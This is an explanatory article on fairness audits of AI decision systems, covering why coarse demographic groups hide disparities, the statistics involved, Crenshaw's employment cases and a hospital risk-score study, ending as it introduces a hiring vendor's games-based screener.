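# Fairness Evaluation by Fine-Grained Demographic Groups, and What Coarse Audits Miss

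## What a fairness audit measures, and why the choice of groups matters

A fairness audit checks whether an AI system treats some groups of people worse than others. An auditor takes a record of the system's decisions, such as whom it shortlisted or whose scan it flagged, sorts the people into groups, and calculates the same statistics for each group. Researchers call this disaggregated evaluation, as opposed to calculating a single score for everyone.

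Hiring shows why fairness audits matter. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Charlotte Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), observes that many workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners. She warns that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot give. An audit by group partly avoids this problem, because it requires only the decisions, not an account of how the software reached them. But the auditor has to choose which groups to compare. A screener can reject men and women at similar rates, and Black and white applicants at similar rates, and still reject Black women at a much higher rate.

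### The basic measures

In a hypothetical case, a company uses a program to screen 600 applicants for one job and later learns which of them were qualified.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Qualified applicants | 200 | 80 | 280 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 160 | 48 | 208 |
| Unqualified but shortlisted | 40 | 24 | 64 |
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 47% |
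| Selection rate | 50% | 36% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 74% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A group's base rate is how often the outcome the system tries to predict occurs in that group, which here is the share of its applicants who are qualified. Its selection rate is the share of the group that receives the favourable outcome, here a place on the shortlist. Its impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest selection rate. For Group B, that is 36 divided by 50, or 0.72.

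The other two measures concern mistakes. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the system flags. The program flagged 80% of the qualified people in Group A and only 60% of those in Group B. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the system wrongly flags, and it is 20% for both groups.

The EEOC's guidelines on employee selection (1978) give American employers a rule of thumb, which treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". By this rule, Group B's figure of 0.72 would count against the company. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November.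 By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The measures fit together in one equation:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

For Group B that gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36. Two different changes to the program would each raise Group B's selection rate to 44% and its impact ratio to 0.88, above the four-fifths line. In the first, the program would recognise 80% of qualified people in Group B, as it does in Group A, and the remaining gap would come entirely from the difference in base rates. In the second, it would still miss two in five of Group B's qualified applicants but would select 40 of the group's 120 unqualified ones. An auditor who looked only at selection rates could not tell the two resulting programs apart, although the second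 is worse for qualified people in Group B.

Auditors use selection rates mostly because they need only a list of decisions and a group label for each person. The true positive rate also requires knowing whether each person was actually qualified, and an employer seldom learns how good the people it rejected would have been.

Which error matters most depends on the decision. If a flag leads to something good, such as an interview, the system harms qualified people by missing them, so an auditor will look first at true positive rates. False positives cause the harm when a flag leads to something bad, such as a high risk score before a trial.

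### Three ways an audit can be coarse

The table used two predefined groups, A and B. In a real audit, the auditor has to define the groups using one or more axes, such as race, gender, age or disability. Each axis has categories, such as "Asian" or, more finely, "Korean". People who share a category on every axis under consideration, such as Black women over 60, form a subgroup. Granularity is how finely the auditor divides people, by splitting categories, combining axes, or both. An audit can be too coarse in three ways.

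The categories within an axis can be broad. The EEOC guidelines, for example, call for records on five racial and ethnic groups. One combines Asians and Pacific Islanders, and another, Hispanic, includes people of Mexican, Cuban and South American origin. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, point out that "Asian Pacific Islander" groups together Hmong, Cambodian, Japanese and Asian Indian people. The label dates from the late 1960s, when an initiative inspired by the Black civil rights movement set out to unite disparate groups. That was a sensible reason to build a coalition, but it doesn't ensure that a model will perform equally well for everyone in it. IBM's AI Fairness 360, a widely known toolkit, used even broader racial categories, White and Non-White, for the many algorithms that could handle only two values.

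An audit can also examine one demographic attribute at a time, comparing men with women and then comparing racial groups, but never looking at combinations of sex and race. The EEOC's record-keeping list likewise includes sex and the racial and ethnic groups as separate categories, but does not mention Black women or Hispanic men.

Finally, an auditor can pool results from different jobs, sites or uses of a system. If a vendor sells the same screener to a hospital chain and a trucking firm, a single impact ratio across all its customers is a poor measure of the screener's effect at either company. The EEOC guidelines instead assess selection job by job. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, an employer may add evidence from a longer period or from similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere. The guidelines also allow pooling across the stages of hiring. If the whole process for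 a job shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually don't examine its individual steps, so a résumé screen that disadvantages one group can go unnoticed when a later stage offsets the effect.

These problems are worth distinguishing because they have different fixes. Splitting "Asian" into Korean, Hmong and so on requires new labels, which usually means going back to people and asking. Combining race with gender requires no new labels if someone recorded both for the same people. Separating pooled decisions requires only a record of where each one came from. All three fixes leave fewer people in each group.

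Even a fine-grained audit can only be as good as its demographic labels. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) re-examined the field's best-known dispute, over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had shown that Black and white defendants received high risk scores at different rates, and the company behind COMPAS had reanalysed the same data in its defence. Both sides relied on records from the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, which classified people as Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. When Hanna and colleagues asked one of the journalists how the county had assigned these categories, he did not know. Police elsewhere base such labels on what people say about themselves, state files, or an officer's impression.

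### Black women in court

The idea that one-axis comparisons miss people comes from employment law. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) examined lawsuits that Black women brought against their employers under Title VII, the part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act that bans job discrimination. The word "intersectional", which describes matters concerning people defined by two or more axes together, comes from that article.

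Crenshaw's first case was a suit by five Black women against General Motors (GM) and the car workers' union. The Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), sets out the facts. Before 1970 the St. Louis plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. Other women made car seats in the plant's "cushion room", but none of them were Black. GM then began to hire Black women, most of them in 1973, and had 155 by the end of that year. When a recession came in January 1974, the company laid off its newest workers first, and the workforce fell from 8,561 to 6,378. The plant's "selection rate" for keeping a job was about 75% overall, but the janitor was the only Black woman who kept hers.

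The five women wanted to sue as Black women. The trial court refused in 1976, ruling that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It then considered the two claims separately. The sex claim failed, in part because GM had hired women before Title VII took effect, though Crenshaw points out that those women were white. The judge thought the race claim viable but wanted to merge it with another suit against GM, and when the judge in that suit declined, he dismissed the whole case. Short retellings sometimes say, not quite accurately, that the court rejected the race claim because GM employed Black men.

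On appeal, the Eighth Circuit did "not subscribe entirely" to this reasoning and revived the race claim. The women still lost on the layoffs because the Supreme Court had just held that a neutral seniority system is lawful even if it carries forward the effects of discrimination from before the Act. DeGraffenreid is therefore a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Crenshaw acknowledged that other courts had ruled the other way, including the Fifth Circuit, which held in Jefferies (1980) that Title VII does protect Black women.

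Crenshaw argued that judges had based their understanding of sex discrimination on what happens to white women, and of race discrimination on what happens to Black men, so Black women were protected only as far as their experience matched one or the other. Crenshaw called this a "single-axis framework" and thought that even the more sympathetic courts treated Black women's claims as a departure from the standard kind.

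In Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, another of Crenshaw's cases, the plaintiff had too little data to prove a disparity, a common problem in audits of small groups. Moore said that the company passed over Black women for promotion. Between 1976 and 1979, no Black woman held a job in the top five labour grades, and Black women's share of first-level supervisors ranged from zero to 2.2%. DeGraffenreid had not been allowed to bring a claim for Black women as a group, but Moore was restricted to that group. Because she had complained as a Black woman, the court would not let her represent all women or all Black employees, so she could use only statistics on Black women. The court then narrowed the pool to Black women it considered qualified, and noted that promoting just two Black women to supervisor would have closed the gap. With a sample that small, Moore could not have shown a disparity that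 satisfied the court, even if the company had discriminated.

Crenshaw argued that the experience of Black women is greater than the sum of racism and sexism, and that the frameworks themselves needed rethinking, which takes more than dividing data into smaller groups. Wang and colleagues, writing from the technical side, acknowledge that any statistic for "Black women" treats them as a uniform block, which is one reason much research on intersectionality is qualitative. An audit by subgroup uses only the part of Crenshaw's idea that can be measured.

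### The advice to evaluate finely

Machine learning was slow to adopt intersectional testing. Hanna and colleagues credit Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of commercial face-analysis software, with helping to establish it. Methods for building fair models lagged behind. In 2022 Wang and colleagues searched nine major AI conferences for papers on fairness and bias, kept the 58 with at least 75 citations, and picked out the 26 that proposed a fairness algorithm. Only 16 of these algorithms could handle anything beyond a two-valued attribute such as White and Non-White, and 7 of those 16 papers reported results on more than one axis.

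This evidence is dated and rough. Papers take time to collect 75 citations, so the sample leans towards work published some years before 2022, and it covers methods for training models, not audits of finished products. Still, other researchers were building on these papers, and nearly three-quarters of them gave no results for more than one axis.

Wang and colleagues found that finer racial labels sometimes helped when training a model and sometimes did not. For evaluation, they simply advised working "at the most fine-grained level possible". If a dataset lacks demographic axes or categories that an expert would expect to matter, its owners should consider collecting more labels, with privacy in mind. If the result for a small group is noisy, the auditor can add error bars and also report the result for the larger group that contains it.

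It is good advice, but they argued for it more than they tested it. Their experiments compared training methods and used fine-grained evaluation throughout to judge them. They left the problem of noisy measurements in small groups to others, and in their case study of Asian and Pacific Islander categories they dropped any group with fewer than 300 people. Their advice therefore depends heavily on the word "possible" and on their qualifier "generally".

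If every subgroup fared about as well as the broad group that contains it, splitting the groups would only add noise. The case for auditing finer groups therefore depends on how often real systems fail people whom a coarse audit counts as well served.

Another question is which axes are enough. The EEOC's two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups make 10 subgroups. Adding four age bands and a yes-or-no question about disability makes 80, so the 600 applicants in the made-up case would average seven or eight per subgroup. Auditors can't include every axis, and the advice to make groups as fine as possible doesn't help them decide where to stop.

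Collecting demographic labels also puts privacy at risk. Someone has to ask people for their race, disability or sexuality, and then store the answers. The finer the groups, the closer a published result comes to describing a particular person. The only Black woman at the St. Louis plant in 1969 was a janitor, so any statistic about Black women there would have described her alone.

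## How averages and one-axis checks hide disparities

A group's error rate is the average of its subgroups' error rates, weighted by subgroup size. Coarse audits miss disparities mostly because a small subgroup barely changes this average, and subgroups with opposite problems can cancel each other out.

### Dilution

Suppose a system makes errors on 30% of Black women over 60, who are 2% of the people in the data, and on 5% of everyone else. The overall error rate is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.5%. Even if the system made errors on all of these women, the overall rate would only reach 6.9%.

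Comparing groups helps, but only to the extent that the subgroup fills the group. Here are the error rates if half the people in the data are women, 10% are Black and 5% are Black women:

| Group | Share of the group who are Black women over 60 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2% | 5.5% |
| Women | 4% | 6% |
| Black people | 20% | 10% |
| Black women | 40% | 15% |
| Black women over 60 | 100% | 30% |

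An audit by gender would find an error rate of 6% for women and 5% for men, a gap few auditors would pursue. An audit by race would find a substantial gap, 10% for Black people and 5% for everyone else, but it would mislead about who is affected, because four in five Black people in this example have the same 5% error rate as everyone else.

### Cancellation

In the next example, a screening program shortlists people from four subgroups of equal size.

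| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| White | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checked race and gender separately would find a 50% selection rate for every group. But the worst-off subgroups have an impact ratio of 0.67 (40% divided by 60%), below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) gave a more extreme example in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, a classifier that accepts every Black man, every white woman and nobody else. They also found subgroup violations of this kind after applying standard machine-learning methods to real data. Matilla, Němeček and colleagues (2025) built a larger artificial example in *humancompatible.detect*, with three races and four age bands. Every race and every age band has the same acceptance rate, yet nobody in the youngest band of one race is accepted.

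For subgroup gaps to cancel exactly in separate checks by race and gender, they must follow a pattern unlike the discrimination most people picture. In a two-by-two table, if Black women fall below the average, Black men must be above it for the racial averages to match, and white women must be above it for the gender averages to match. White men must then fall below the average too, and they do just as badly as Black women if the four subgroups are the same size.

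The pattern is much less odd when the subgroups are unequal in size. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants: 50 Black women, 50 Black men, 450 white women and 450 white men. If the program shortlists 15, 35, 235 and 215 of them respectively, the shortlisting rate is still exactly 50% for both races and both genders, but it is 48% for white men and 30% for Black women. Exact cancellation is probably still rare, but partial cancellation can bring a one-axis gap under an auditor's threshold.

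### Pooling over jobs

Pooling results from different jobs can hide disparities in the same way. If the same four numbers described warehouse and office jobs instead of Black and white applicants, the program would shortlist 60% of men and 40% of women for the warehouse, and 40% of men and 60% of women for the office. Each job would have an impact ratio of 0.67, but the pooled ratio would be 1.

Pooling can also produce a gap that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose the program shortlists 60% of warehouse applicants and 20% of office applicants, regardless of gender. If 300 of 400 men apply to the warehouse and 300 of 400 women apply to the office, the pooled rates are 50% for men and 30% for women. This gap doesn't show that the program treats men and women differently for the same job, though it may still be a reason to ask why the office is so much harder to get into.

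### Why splitting groups never narrows the gap

A group's selection rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them or higher than the highest. If a program shortlists 45% of women, at least one subgroup of women must have a rate of 45% or less, and at least one must have a rate of 45% or more. So when an auditor splits the groups in a coarse audit, the highest rate can't fall and the lowest can't rise. This means the gap between them can't shrink, and the impact ratio of the worst-off group can't improve.

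Foulds, Islam and colleagues proved this for combinations of axes in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018), and Maheshwari and colleagues used the same argument for their own fairness measure in *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023). The argument works equally well for splitting a category such as "Asian".

The result survives even Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses when someone pools the data. Foulds and colleagues illustrate this with invented university admissions, adapting figures from a study of kidney-stone treatments:

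| | Gender A | Gender B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 93% | 87% | 88% |
| Race 2 | 73% | 69% | 72% |
| Both | 78% | 83% | |

Gender A does better within each race but worse overall, because three-quarters of its applicants belong to race 2, which has the lower admission rates. Admission rates differ by 5 points between genders, 16 between races, and 24 between the best-off and worst-off subgroups.

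If a coarse audit finds a gap, a finer audit of the same data will therefore find one at least as large, but a coarse audit that finds no gap doesn't limit what the finer one could find. Starting at the finest level also saves the auditor work. Ten axes with two categories each make 1,024 full intersections, but 59,048 groups if one also counts every broader combination, such as "women" or "disabled women". Under the measure that Foulds and colleagues propose, a limit on the gap among the 1,024 intersections also holds for the broader groups.

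But the guarantee applies only to the highest and lowest rates among all groups. It doesn't cover the gap between men and women within each job, which disappeared in the warehouse example when the data were split by job. It also fails if the auditor drops small subgroups, as Wang and colleagues did, because those subgroups may have the most extreme rates.

Some measures make a disparity look smaller when groups are divided more finely. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's distance from the overall rate by the group's share of the population, which makes the result easier to estimate reliably from a sample. Suppose a program shortlists 40% of women and 60% of men, and women are half the applicants. Women are 10 points below the overall rate of 50%, so they score 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. If they are split into ten equal subgroups, each still shortlisted at 40%, each subgroup scores only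 0.5 points, although nothing has changed for anyone. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) therefore recommends monitoring single axes and subgroups together. Foulds and colleagues also object that the weighting can make extreme treatment of a minority look acceptable just because the minority is small.

Even randomly splitting a fairly treated group will usually widen the measured gap by chance, so a wider gap after splitting doesn't prove unfairness. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that when a system rejects half of all people, at least nine people in a subgroup of ten must be rejected for the disadvantage to be statistically significant.

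### Measures that do not average

The overall selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are each a weighted average of the group rates, but the weights differ. In the earlier hiring table, the overall true positive rate of 74% is the average of 80% and 60%, weighted by the number of qualified people in each group rather than the number of applicants.

Auditors use the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for systems that score people, for example on their risk of reoffending. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance.

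AUC is computed over pairs of people, one positive case and one negative, who can come from different subgroups. Suppose one subgroup has a positive case that scores 0.9 and a negative case that scores 0.7, while another has a positive at 0.5 and a negative at 0.2. Each subgroup has an AUC of 1. The combined group has four pairs, and one is in the wrong order because the second subgroup's positive scores below the first subgroup's negative, so its AUC is 0.75. An auditor who computed AUC only within each subgroup would not see this problem, even though a single cut-off of 0.6 would miss the second subgroup's positive case and flag the first subgroup's negative one.

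Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed measuring these cross-group pairs directly. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, give the general formula for any number of groups:

AUC = sum over all i and j of wᵢⱼ × AUCᵢⱼ

Here AUCᵢⱼ compares the positives of group i with the negatives of group j, and wᵢⱼ is those pairs' share of all positive–negative pairs. Calculating AUC separately for each group leaves out every term where i and j differ. AUC can also mislead in the more familiar way, when a high overall figure hides a low one for a single group. In Sudjianto and Liu's six-person example, the overall AUC is 0.89 while one of the two groups has an AUC of 0.5.

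Auditors who want a measure for scores that does average can use the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. They can also compare groups at the cut-off actually in use. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) shows that when groups have different score distributions, their AUCs weight the same cut-offs differently, so even a fair-looking comparison of two AUCs may be a poor guide to the decisions people receive.

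### How much of the variation a coarse audit captures

Rates that average also allow an auditor to put a number on what a coarse audit leaves out. The variance of the subgroup rates, weighted by size, splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = variance between the coarse groups + average variance within them

In the cancellation example, each subgroup is 10 points from the average, so the total variance is 10² = 100. The variance between races and the variance between genders are both zero, so all of the total variance lies within the groups that a one-axis audit compares.

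In the dilution example, the total is 12.25. Gender accounts for 0.25 of that, or 2%, and race for 2.25, or 18%. Race and gender together account for 39%, and the rest appears only when the auditor adds age.

Health researchers often do a related calculation with a method called MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy), which estimates how much of the variation among individuals lies between subgroups. *Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers* reports that 23.2% of the variation in whether people had a primary care provider lay between subgroups. Age alone explained 48.4% of this between-subgroup variation and gender alone 5%, so an audit by gender would have missed nearly all of this variation.

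Dividing people into more subgroups does not necessarily explain more of the variation between individuals. Humbert (2024), in *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy*, used a survey of over 42,000 people about gender-based violence in European research organisations and found no significant relationship between the number of subgroups and the share of variance that lay between subgroups. This is one survey on one subject, but it is a reason not to assume that every added axis will reveal more.

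A small share isn't reassuring by itself, however. In the cancellation example, the impact ratio is 0.67 even though differences between subgroups make up only 4% of the variance in individual outcomes, or about 5% on the logistic scale that MAIHDA uses for yes-or-no outcomes. The share is small because most of the variation is between people in the same subgroup, some of whom get shortlisted while others don't.

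### Additive and intersectional disadvantage

A subgroup can do badly because two separate penalties add up, such as one for race and one for gender, or because it faces a penalty specific to that subgroup. Three hypothetical programs show the difference, again with subgroups of equal size. The last column is the rate for Black women, minus the rates for Black men and white women, plus the rate for white men. It is zero when the race and gender penalties simply add up.

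| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Impact ratio on each axis | Worst subgroup's impact ratio | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two penalties | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0 |
| One subgroup penalised | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0.83 | 0.67 | −20 |
| Full cancellation | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.67 | −40 |

The first program takes 10 points off for being Black and 10 for being a woman. It has no rule specific to Black women, but only they lose 20 points. The program passes the four-fifths test on race and on gender but fails it for Black women. An audit by subgroup is therefore useful even when there is no interaction between race and gender.

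In the second program, Black men and white women do as well as white men, so only Black women are disadvantaged. This is closer to what Crenshaw described. An engineer looking for the cause in the first program can find and fix what disadvantages women and what disadvantages Black people separately, but in the second program the engineer needs to find something that affects only Black women. The distinction can also matter in court, as in the GM case, where the judge would consider race and sex only separately.

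The interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. If being Black and being a woman each cut a person's chances by a sixth, the rates would be 60%, 50%, 50% and 41.7%. There is no interaction on a multiplicative scale, but the last column, which uses an additive scale, would show +1.7. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which searches for interactions in how language models rate people, uses the additive scale and calls this a working definition rather than intersectionality theory's own. It also shows that when an audit compares a subgroup only with single-attribute groups, additive effects alone are enough to make the subgroup look intersectional.

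### Can common metrics tell them apart?

In the table above, the worst subgroup's impact ratio is the same for all three programs, so any metric based on that ratio will give them the same score. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested this more broadly with five synthetic sets of 10,000 loan applicants, each set spanning two genders and two races. The first set had no bias, the second had bias on a single axis, the third had two additive biases, the fourth had only an interaction between race and gender, and the fifth combined all of these biases.

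They then applied four published metrics to the loan decisions, including the size-weighted measure from Kearns and colleagues and one based on the ratio of the lowest subgroup rate to the highest. The additive data scored higher than the interaction-only data, and the data with both kinds of bias scored highest. When Kanubala and Valera trained a model on each dataset and applied eight metrics to its predictions, additive bias again produced the higher scores. Strengthening either kind of bias raised the scores, so an auditor can't tell from a high score alone which kind is present.

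That last finding is solid because it follows from the formulas. The ranking of additive above intersectional bias is less certain because it depends on how strong the researchers made each one. They set the additive effects at 0.85 and 0.90 and the interaction at 2.00, and other settings might have reversed the order. Their interaction-only data also don't meet their own definition, which requires no gap on either axis. They changed the outcome for one subgroup, as in the second program in the table, and that also changes the averages for the subgroup's race and gender.

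Kanubala and Valera rescaled each metric so that its lowest score across the five datasets became zero. A near-zero score for the unbiased data therefore shows mainly that this dataset scored lowest, which is less reassuring than it looks. Because the study used only two categories per axis and no real data, it can't show how often either pattern occurs. Its modest practical lesson is that auditors should publish the subgroup rates, from which anyone can work out the interaction, and not just a single "intersectional fairness" score.

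### When one-axis results are enough

Sometimes an auditor has only one-axis results, or subgroups too small to measure. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, worked out what one-axis results can still guarantee about intersectional fairness.

Their starting point is a special case in which race and gender are independent twice over. They must be independent among all applicants, meaning that the proportion of women is the same in every race. They must also be independent among the people who receive the same decision. Then the rate for Black women follows from the one-axis rates:

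rate for Black women = overall rate × (rate for Black people ÷ overall rate) × (rate for women ÷ overall rate)

As a result, the impact ratios multiply. Two axes with ratios of 0.9 give a worst subgroup at 0.81.

This works well for the first program in the table, where 0.82 × 0.82 gives the correct 0.67. It gives 0.69 for the second, which is close, and 1 for the third, which is badly wrong. Race and gender are independent among the applicants in all three cases, so the error must come from the decisions. Half the people the third program shortlists are Black and half are women. If race and gender were independent among them, a quarter would be Black women, but only a fifth are. Molina and Loiseau give a similar counterexample with subgroup rates of 25% and 75%.

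Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so they also proved a version for near-independence. It works with the logarithms of the ratios, which turns multiplying into adding:

largest log-ratio between subgroups ≤ sum of the largest one-axis log-ratios + 2√2 × s ÷ √δ

Here s measures how far the data are from meeting the two conditions, and is zero when they hold exactly. The guarantee may fail for a share δ of the comparisons between subgroups, where each comparison involves two people drawn at random from those who got the same decision.

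With δ at 10%, the first program has an s of about 0.01, and the formula guarantees an impact ratio of at least 0.61, close to the true 0.67. The third program has an s of about 0.2, and the guaranteed minimum drops to 0.17, which rules out very little. The guarantee also exempts 10% of comparisons, which can leave out the small subgroups that dilution hides. A subgroup with 2% of the people takes part in only about 4% of the comparisons, so a system could fail it completely and the guarantee would still hold.

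Molina and Loiseau say that their bounds are "not very effective" and that real data almost never satisfy the exact conditions. Multiplying the one-axis ratios worked better. They tested this on a model that predicted poverty from 2.5 million records of 1990 US census data, using 12 different sets of eight axes, and on average the results were reasonably close to the true worst case. The results were closer when they first combined some axes, where there was enough data, and treated only the combinations as independent. But an approximation that is good on average can still miss a system where the gaps cancel.

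A coarse audit can clear a system only if the one-axis ratios are still acceptable when multiplied together. This is hard to achieve, since even five ratios of 0.95 multiply to 0.77. The auditor also needs evidence that the axes are close to independent among the people who get each decision. Checking this requires labels on several axes for the same people, and an auditor who has those labels can usually calculate the subgroup rates directly. The bounds are mainly useful for subgroups too small for direct calculation, because the auditor can estimate s from the whole dataset.

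## What finer audits found in medicine, hiring and face analysis

Invented tables can show that a coarse audit might miss a disparity, but not how often this happens. To measure that, researchers need records detailed enough to audit the same system at coarse and fine levels and compare the results, and such records are hard to get. Of two studies that had them, one split racial categories at a Boston hospital and the other split a hiring vendor's results by job.

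### Splitting racial categories in an emergency department

A clinical risk score estimates how likely a patient is to have a given outcome, so that staff can decide whom to treat first. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) tested five such scores on 418,000 emergency department visits by 201,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients could describe themselves with a broad label, such as "Asian", or a narrower one, such as "Asian - Chinese", which gave the researchers 4 coarse groups and 26 granular ones.

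| Coarse group | Patients | Granular groups | Gave only the broad label | Smallest granular group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 126,000 | 6 | 92% | Portuguese (586 patients) |
| Black | 32,000 | 4 | 83% | Caribbean (1,574) |
| Hispanic/Latino | 14,000 | 11 | 9% | Cuban (250) |
| Asian | 11,000 | 5 | 39% | Korean (500) |

People who gave only the broad label formed a granular group of their own, so 4 of the 26 groups are really "not specified".

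Two of the scores, NEWS and CART, are simple formulas that earlier researchers built from vital signs and age. The other three are statistical models that the team trained on 64 facts about each visit. One predicted admission to hospital, which followed about 45% of visits. Another predicted death in hospital or a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, which followed 6%. The last predicted a return to the emergency department within 72 hours, which followed 3%.

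The team judged the scores by false positive rate, false negative rate (the share of actual positives that a score misses), AUC and precision–recall area. Precision–recall area is high when a score finds most of the true cases with few false alarms.

Three outcomes, four coarse groups and four measures gave 48 comparisons between a coarse group and the granular groups within it. In 34 of them, at least one granular group differed significantly from the coarse group, even after correction for the number of tests. False positive rates differed in all 12 of their comparisons, but AUC differed in only 6 of 12. NEWS and CART were less accurate overall but performed poorly for many of the same groups, so the pattern isn't specific to the newly trained models.

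The researchers then compared the differences within coarse groups with the differences between them. For each of the 12 pairs of outcome and measure, they calculated the standard deviation across the four coarse groups. They did the same across the granular groups within each coarse group, and averaged those four figures. The spread within coarse groups was larger for 9 of the 12 pairs, and in some cases more than twice as large. If this holds generally, a typical study of racial bias in medicine examines the smaller part of the variation, because it compares the coarse groups.

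Small groups give noisy results, though, and noise alone would make granular groups look more spread out. To check, the team randomly shrank the coarse groups to the same average size as the granular ones and measured the spread again. The same 9 pairs gave the same result. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because 24 of the 26 granular groups are smaller than average, so their results are noisier than those of an average-sized group.

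The comparison also gives every granular group equal weight, so the 250 Cuban patients count as much as the 4,169 Puerto Ricans. It therefore measures how much groups differ, not how many patients a coarse audit misdescribes. Most White patients gave only the broad label, so they dominate the White average, which probably describes them fairly well.

### Why the scores worked differently

For admissions and critical outcomes, none of the four measures correlated significantly with a group's size, but two did for return visits. Size was an obvious possible explanation because models often do worse on people who are rare in their training data.

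Base rates explained much more. Groups with unusual outcome rates tended to have unusual false positive rates, false negative rates and areas under the precision–recall curve, with rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.88. AUC had no such correlation but still varied between groups, so base rates don't explain all the differences.

Part of the reason was that the groups arrived with different illnesses. Compared with other Asian patients, Indian patients had more hypothyroidism, Chinese patients more kidney failure and Korean patients more alcohol abuse. The same fact about a patient could also predict outcomes differently in different groups. To test this, Movva and colleagues fitted one regression that gave each fact the same weight for every granular group, and another that let the weights vary. For admissions and critical outcomes, the second fitted significantly better in all four coarse groups.

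One of the weights that varied was for the triage rating, a severity score from 1 to 5 that a nurse assigns on arrival. If nurses applied the same standard to everyone, a given rating should predict the same risk of intensive care or death in every group. It didn't in three of the four coarse groups. Adding the same few points to every score in a granular group can't fix this, because it doesn't change the order of patients within the group, and so doesn't change the group's AUC.

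The results for Brazilian patients show how a coarse category can hide poor performance on a smaller group within it. Movva and colleagues followed Census guidance in counting the 820 Brazilian patients as White, a choice some scholars dispute. All three trained models had a significantly lower area under the precision–recall curve for Brazilians than for White patients overall. The hospital admitted Brazilians less often than other White patients. The admission model missed a larger share of the Brazilians who were admitted, but wrongly predicted admission less often for the rest. Brazilians were 0.7% of the White group, so even getting every prediction about them wrong would have changed the group's average error rate by less than a percentage point.

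The researchers interpret this as the model underestimating Brazilians' risk, but these error rates don't fully establish that. Even a model that estimates everyone's risk correctly will put a smaller share of people over the cut-off in a group with more low-risk people, which tends to raise the false-negative rate and lower the false-positive rate. A lower base rate also directly reduces the area under the precision–recall curve. The study did find that calibration, meaning how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes, varied significantly across granular groups. The model therefore probably has real faults to fix, but they may not account for the whole gap for Brazilians.

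All these results come from one emergency department. Movva and colleagues expect the pattern to vary by hospital and region, so a score that performs poorly for Korean patients in Boston may not do so in Los Angeles. The labels are also incomplete, since only about a fifth of patients named a narrower group. The rest may have had no narrower identity, not found it on the form, or not realised they could give it. Black patients who did name a narrower group had fewer illnesses than those who didn't, perhaps because more of them were immigrants.

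Other medical datasets don't always allow this kind of split. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) tested a COVID-19 risk model on records with unusually detailed labels, including 8 answers about race and 48 about ethnicity. The sample was still too small to divide Hispanic or Latino patients by race, so the researchers had to treat them as a separate group.

A coarse category can also fail an audit without showing which patients the model treats differently, so a hospital can't tell how to respond. The review *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a study by Lucas and colleagues of four models that predict readmission after colorectal cancer surgery, using data on 112,077 patients. By the four-fifths test, the models were fair to Black patients compared with White patients. They failed only for "Other", a mixed category with less than 6% of the patients,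 some of whom may have belonged in another category.

### Splitting a hiring vendor's results by job

Pymetrics sold employers a screening system in which job applicants played short online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then marked each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend".

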